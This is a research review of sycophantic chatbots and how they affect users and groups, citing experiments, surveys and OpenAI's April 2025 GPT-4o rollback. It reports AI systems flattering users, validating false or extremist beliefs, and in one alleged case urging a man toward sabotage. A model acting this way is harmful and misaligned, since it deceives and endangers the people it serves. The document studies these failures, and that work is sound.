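Agreeable chatbots may later harm people's dealings with one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an experiment in which 592 people discussed a personal problem with an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the agreeable one expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 standard deviations). These are small differences in expectation after one conversation, and nobody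 observed the participants talking to a friend, partner or relative afterwards.

A longer experiment with 1,364 people assigned some of them to discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Users of an agreeable version rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of a neutral version. They did not spend less time with other people. The most likely explanation is that the agreeable chatbot changed the standard by which they judged social contact. Users of the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points among users of the agreeable one.

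Emotional spirals with a chatbot resemble co-rumination, the psychological term for friends going over the same troubles again and again and deepening each other's distress. A chatbot can also dwell on a grievance, and it never gets tired or changes the subject. But it has no distress of its own to deepen, so only the user can carry a worse mood to other people, whereas both friends can after ruminating together.

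The results of the three-week experiment do not look much like co-rumination. People felt better after talking to the agreeable chatbot than after talking to the neutral one, though this advantage did not grow over time. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single agreeable conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. Neither result rules out co-rumination among people in serious distress, who may return to the same subject every night for months.

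Heavy use and dependence are harder to interpret, because unhappy people may seek out chatbots. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey on mental health, people more prone to delusional thinking reported more compulsive chatbot use (a correlation of 0.45) and were more likely to hide the extent of their use from family and therapists (0.42). These correlations would look the same whether chatbot use made people more prone to delusional thinking, delusional thinking led people to use chatbots, or both.

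There is very little evidence on emotional cascades. No study seems to have tracked whether an emotion spreads from a chatbot conversation through the user to a third person. The closest evidence is the drop in hostility on Reddit after ChatGPT's release, but its cause is uncertain. An agreeable chatbot might dampen contagion by taking complaints that would otherwise upset a friend, or amplify it by making people surer of their grievances. Researchers could test this by giving a chatbot to one member of each couple and tracking the other's mood.

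### Certainty and doubt in a global survey

The same survey is the source of a popular claim that chatbots entrench beliefs more than social media does. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* says the survey had over 2,000 participants across 70 countries. The original account, the Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, reports two separate samples of 1,033 and 1,055 people. The figure of 70 countries comes from the project's index, where it is the total for all seven survey rounds, which had more than 6,000 participants. The comparison with social media may rest on only one of the two samples, about a thousand people.

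| Reported effect on important beliefs | AI | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| More certain | 44.5% | 38.5% |
| Less certain | 4.8% | 13.9% |
| Neither | 50.7% | 47.6% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the published figures. Even with a thousand respondents, the gap in doubt is too large to be explained by sampling error. The gap in certainty is much smaller, and about half of the respondents reported neither effect from either source.

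Self-reports show how people experience the two technologies, but they are poor evidence of how people's beliefs changed, because people often misjudge what has influenced them, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did. Feeds also show people hostile opinions they didn't ask for, while many chatbot conversations never touch an important belief. And doubt is not always an improvement, since a false post can make someone unsure that vaccines are safe, while asking a chatbot can make them surer.

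The project also found that 13.7% of respondents had noticed reality-distorting effects of AI in a close friend or partner. This is roughly a thousand times the rate in the Tennessee records, but the two are hardly comparable because several respondents could know the same person, and "reality-distorting" can cover anything from a silly theory to psychosis.

### Chatbots tested with extremist users

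Surveys and clinical records rarely capture extremists' conversations with chatbots, so *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) simulated them. The three researchers work at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism. Two analysts played users with antisemitic, misogynist or anti-migrant leanings who were curious, convinced or ready to act. They held 180 ten-exchange conversations across ten chatbots and scored every reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical).

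Arya, the chatbot of the far-right platform Gab, gave high-risk replies 162 times out of 180, often adding conspiracy claims that the user had not asked for. About one in 30 replies from the nine mainstream chatbots were high-risk, and the high-risk replies more often endorsed a conspiracy theory than urged violence. Nomi and Replika, companion apps that offer simulated friendship or romance, accepted the user's view without challenge in 49% and 42% of their replies, respectively. Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok did so in 3% to 7% of theirs, and Gemini in 24%.

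The researchers configured the companions to be edgy, loyal and free of judgement, which may partly explain the companions' results. The average risk score of mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, where a score of 2 means that the chatbot engaged with the topic without endorsing it. Dukić and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken over time, but the analysts were also free to press harder wherever they noticed a weakness.

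These tests measured chatbots' replies, not changes in real people's beliefs. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* makes this point about Claude, the only chatbot tested that consistently calmed conversations. Nobody knows whether its replies would have changed an extremist's mind. The same caution applies to Arya, whose users may have chosen it because they already agreed with it.

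### From private spirals to groups

Some private spirals have endangered other people. Before the attack at Windsor in 2021, a man with an AI "girlfriend" on Replika came to see assassinating Queen Elizabeth II as a moral act. Dukić and colleagues note that the chatbot affirmed him without explicitly advocating terrorism. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* describes a more recent case, in which a lawsuit alleges that Google's Gemini persuaded Jonathan Gavalas that federal agents were watching him and sent him to Miami's airport to destroy a truck. No truck came, and he later killed himself. Google replied that the conversations were part of a long role-play. Each case involved one person and one chatbot, so neither shows a belief spreading through a group.

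The chat logs contain a few attempts to recruit others. One user tried to found a church and wrote as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. Two users felt compelled to report their discoveries to authorities such as the media or scientific institutions. The logs do not show that anybody joined them.

A spiral could spread from one person to another through copied text. In one log, a user asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into new conversations, where the chatbot described the result as "emergent behavior". Other people could paste in such a message just as easily, and if they came to believe in the same awakened being, the delusion would have spread to them. This is speculation, since only the original user reused the message in the study. People do exchange chatbot revelations in online forums, but a forum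 can grow by attracting people who already believe as well as by persuading new ones, and nobody seems to have measured which happens more.

When people hide their chatbot use from family and therapists, they lose the chance of being corrected, but their beliefs and emotions are also less likely to spread to others. The one group that clearly formed around these emotional and delusional spirals, the Human Line Project, exists to help people recover from them.

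Withdrawing a popular model can produce a collective reaction even if users don't persuade each other. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Since everyone lost the same model at once, thousands of people could have been upset independently. To find contagion, researchers would have to show that the distress spread to people who had not used the model, much as Coviello and colleagues traced the effect of rain to friends in dry cities. Attachment to a chatbot is well documented in individuals. Users in the chat-log study devised rituals and coded messages to keep "their" chatbot from being erased, and one came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die.

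## Design properties that make a chatbot stabilizing or destabilizing

OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o for flattering users too much, before users fought to keep the model in August 2025. The withdrawal shows that a few ordinary design choices can make a chatbot more sycophantic within days, and that a company's tests can miss the change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy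 in GPT‑4o*.

The cause lay in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. That is plausible, but the company reported no test in which it removed the changes one at a time.

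The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and the company trusted the favourable results. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the training, so a fault that users enjoy can get through both training and the trial.

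OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to block launches over personality or reliability problems, even when user ratings were good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It promised more personalization too, which could work against the other changes.

### Learning from approval

Developers also train models on people's choices between responses. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public datasets of these choices and used a language model to score how much each response agreed with the user.

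| Collection | Preferred response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement is weak and partly justified, because the user was sometimes right. The collections differ most when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the gap between "agreed more" and "agreed less" was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Developers can therefore reduce sycophancy by changing whom they ask for preferences and how they ask.

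A weak preference can have a large effect if training applies it repeatedly. Leaving out ties, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52.5% in the third. Suppose a model wrongly agrees with users in 20% of its answers. Its developers generate pairs of answers, let raters pick the winners, and train the next version to match the winners. If raters favour wrong agreement 59% of the time, the share of answers that wrongly agree grows from 20% to about 59% in ten rounds. At 52.5%, it reaches only 29%. This calculation treats a general taste for agreement as a taste for wrong agreement. It also leaves out any reward for accuracy, so it shows why such a reward matters.

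*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that training on ratings increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are more common among a model's highly rated answers than among all its answers. Developers could check for this condition before training.

Ratings from ordinary use have further flaws. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of developing an engaging chatbot for the public, reports that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They seldom rated clarifying questions, so a model that learned from the ratings would favour long answers over asking what the user meant. The developers did not train on the ratings directly and used them only to help rank candidate answers. The ratings are still worth using, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

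Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose criteria either emphasized or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasizing these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, and values picked at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

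### Warmth

Training a chatbot to be warmer may make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on 1,617 conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten the answers in a warmer style, with the aim of preserving their content. They tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and disinformation. The error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and the averages for the four tests ran from 4.9 to 8.6, although the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points.

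The difference between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and to 11 when the user stated a wrong answer. An unhappy person with a false belief, who most needs an independent view, is therefore especially likely to hear that belief repeated by a warm model. That would strengthen the feedback loop in a private conversation.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth causes the drop in reliability. They trained three models on a larger set of similar conversations, and reliability often fell as much with the original answers as with warmer versions. But Ibrahim and colleagues had also trained three models on answers rewritten in a cold style, and those models performed about as well as they had before the training, or better.

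Model size may explain part of the conflict. The cold-style models were all large, while at least two of the three models in the later study were small, and small models may lose more from any retraining. The later study also partly supports the earlier one. When Shi and colleagues matched the training material to the subjects of their tests, uniformly warm answers still lowered scores on a test of honesty by 9 to 23 points in all three models. Answers whose tone varied with the subject lowered the score by 6 and 8 points in two models and raised it by 20 in the third. Warmth seems safest when developers keep it for emotional conversations and train for firmness elsewhere.

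A cold chatbot has drawbacks too. It gives less comfort, and the blunt chatbot in Hruschka and Appel's experiments left people more hostile to their opponents. In a crisis, however, users may mistake a warm tone for agreement. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve users' well-being, cites families who saw a relative treat ordinary supportive phrases as evidence for a delusion.

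### Memory and personalization

A chatbot with memory can agree with an opinion that the user has not mentioned in the current conversation. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chats from 38 American students. They asked five models for personal advice, with and without material from those chats. A short profile drawn from the chats increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1, so the effect is avoidable.

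Two of the models were also tested on explanations of politics. Their answers reflected the user's views more closely only when the model could infer those views from the chats. Personalization could therefore give two neighbours different accounts of the same event without either asking for a partisan one.

In a larger test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A personal conversation with somebody else also raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly, so part of the effect may come from the social tone of the material rather than from knowledge of the user. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for another danger, that the chatbot will confirm a past event or statement that is not in its memory.

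Memory could make a chatbot more destabilizing. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, an undecided user voices both opinions and so gets support for both, which limits her drift toward a false belief. That limit would disappear if the chatbot stored the false opinion as hers and always favored it when choosing between two true facts. If half of its replies were sycophantic, 52% of all replies would mislead her, even when she was unsure. She would reach 99% confidence in the false belief after about 300 messages on average. Without the stored opinion, her chance of ever reaching that confidence is about 6%. This example assumes that the chatbot never updates the stored opinion and that she never suspects bias.

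Personalization can make mistakes less correlated across a population, because people receive different answers. But if each answer leans towards what its reader already thinks, errors among like-minded people don't cancel out, and they divide each group from the others. Removing a chatbot's memory would limit this tailoring, but users would have to explain their health or work again each time. A compromise is to use stored information for practical details but not for judgements about facts.

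### Facts, accuracy and confidence

The experiments on agreement suggest that one-sided facts move opinions more than friendly phrasing does. A balanced chatbot can dampen a shift in belief by supplying the arguments a user lacks, but it should give each side space in proportion to the evidence. Giving equal space to the claim that vaccines cause autism, for example, would mislead people.

The chatbot also has to check evidence that users supply. *SycEval* (2025), as Iyer describes it, tested three models on mathematics and medicine and found that they most often switched to a wrong answer when the user's objection included a citation. A group of people who cite one another could therefore get the chatbot to agree with them without adding any evidence.

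In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, a truth constraint greatly weakened a chatbot's case for conspiracy theories. A chatbot under this constraint can still use true facts selectively, so the constraint works best together with balanced selection of facts. However, a strictly accurate chatbot sometimes refuses to make a one-sided case that a user wants for a legitimate purpose, such as debate practice.

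A chatbot that overstates its confidence can also spread its errors to all its users. Suppose its answer to a yes-or-no question is right 70% of the time, and each user has an independent clue that is right 75% of the time. If the chatbot claims to be 90% sure, users whose clues disagree will follow it anyway, so there is a 30% chance that everyone is wrong. If it says it is 70% sure, those users will trust their own clues, and in a large population the majority will almost certainly be right.

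There is little direct evidence on whether admitting uncertainty makes a chatbot stabilizing. In one experiment, Gemini's replies about the attack on Donald Trump included advice to be cautious, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of that advice. Needless hedging can also make a settled question look open.

### Variety between models

If everyone consults the same model, they may share its mistakes, which then don't cancel out as independent mistakes can. Guingrich and colleagues add that adopting one belief from a model can change related beliefs, so an error in a central belief, such as whether scientists are honest, could affect a person's views on many subjects. This argument is theoretical, and they have not measured how far such changes go.

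Using several brands of chatbot helps only if their models make different errors, and Spiro found that three leading models made similar forecasting errors. Training models on different evidence should help more than giving the same model several personalities. Random variation between answers, like Grok's contradictory replies about Tel Aviv's airport, is a poor substitute because people can pick the answer they prefer.

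### What companies promise and what models do

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 and OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, set out how the companies want their models to behave. Both oppose sycophancy. The constitution asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions and, by default, not to share its own opinions on divisive issues. It also warns that because Claude talks with so many people, nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

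OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. A user can ask for a one-sided argument, but the model should not give one unasked to suit the user's mood. OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its hidden instructions in products such as ChatGPT. Such instructions affect many users at once, as X's instructions to Grok did.

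OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the October revision, which has five core values and new guidance on using memories and past conversations. One of the values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against both optimizing for "immediate approval" and privately deciding what somebody "really" wants. In his reading, OpenAI relies on rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasizes character and virtue.

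Neither approach guarantees the result. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. It has published test scenarios meant to cover as much of the document as possible. In its own tests, it reports broad improvement over time, though part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer rules.

Outside tests have had mixed results. All 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann checked leaned towards the user, though most leaned less than the chatbot that brought people together. Encouragingly, a memory profile did not make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic, though this does not show how sycophantic it was without one. The models that Hewitt and colleagues tested on politics were released before the latest rules, so their experiment cannot show whether those rules work.

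### Advertising and reputation

Rules may matter less than what earns money. Brady and Finkel expect advertising to reward flattery. Advertising reached hundreds of millions of ChatGPT's free users in February 2026, and within six weeks its annualised revenue exceeded $100 million, from over 600 advertisers. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel reply that a company that depends on attention will gradually favour whatever design keeps people talking, even if nobody alters an answer for an advertiser.

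On the other side, Kotran argues that professional customers pay for accuracy, and OpenAI has promised not to optimize for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit users. Reputation also gives companies a reason to hold back. In April 2025, users in the trial liked the flattering GPT-4o update, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of release because it decided that the wider drawbacks outweighed this short-term approval.

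A more recent change also counts against the simplest form of the advertising argument. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records an October 29, 2026 update that made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people using the free plan or the cheap Go plan, or not signed in. The main GPT-6 model for the more expensive Plus and Pro plans did not change. If advertising already governed such decisions, OpenAI would have had little reason to reduce flattery for free users. But the notes do not specify how flattering either version was, and one update is not enough to establish the long-term trend.

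The dispute is hard to settle from public statements. Researchers could learn more by sending the same questions to free and paid versions of chatbots for several years and recording how balanced the arguments are, how often the replies invite the user to continue, and how the chatbots respond to false beliefs. If the free versions became steadily more flattering as advertising grew, that would support Brady and Finkel.

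### When stability protects an error

A chatbot that dampened every cascade would also dampen those that spread true and urgent news. The first people to notice a new disease, a failing bank or an official cover-up contradict the accepted view. A chatbot trained to be calm and defer to experts could persuade them to keep quiet, which would leave everyone else misinformed. During the Iran war, the alarming report about the bombed school in Minab was true, and a chatbot that merely soothed people would have helped those who denied it.

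The best answer to this objection is to design the chatbot to respond to evidence instead of aiming for calm. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of failing, and a certain credible report is 20 times as likely to appear if the bank is failing as if it is sound. One such report raises the probability of failure to about 17%, and a second, independent one raises it to about 80%. A thousand reposts of the first report add no further evidence. A chatbot that reasoned this way would dampen the panic over the reposts and amplify the warning in the second report.

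Developers can test for this in two ways. They can change the user's opinion while keeping the evidence the same, which should leave the chatbot's conclusion unchanged. They can also change only the evidence, and the conclusion should then move by the right amount, even if it becomes more alarming. Most sycophancy tests vary only the user's opinion. The grading method of Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counts a strong challenge to a valid claim as a mistake. In a population, the corresponding goal is a higher loop gain for true claims than for false ones.

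A chatbot that responds to evidence can still reinforce a mistaken consensus. Its training text repeats the accepted view, and the model may treat that repetition as independent support. The authorities who hold the evidence may also be wrong. A chatbot can limit the harm by saying which sources are independent, what nobody has verified, and what finding would change its answer. It should also leave people free to act on what they know. Mowshowitz summarizes OpenAI's position as warning users about a bad decision but letting them make it. This at least lets people act on private evidence that a cascade would otherwise hide.

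### The properties compared

| Property | Effect on cascades | Strength of evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from approval | Rewards agreement, which can raise loop gain | Moderate: a deployed failure and mixed preference data | Ignoring ratings loses useful complaints |
| Uniform warmth | Makes models likelier to confirm false beliefs, especially for sad users | Moderate, but the cause is disputed | A colder chatbot comforts less and can increase hostility |
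| Memory | Can tailor agreement to each user's stored opinions | Moderate for replies, weak for users' beliefs | Without it, help is less relevant |
| Balanced facts | Supplies arguments that users lack | Fairly strong for single conversations | Can become false balance |
| Truth constraint | Removes invented support but not selective facts | Moderate: one experiment with people, plus models | Blocks some legitimate one-sided requests |
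| Calibrated confidence | Helps people keep using their own evidence | Mostly theoretical | Needless hedging can obscure clear facts |
| Variety between models | Reduces correlated error if models err differently | Mostly theoretical | People may choose the answer they prefer |
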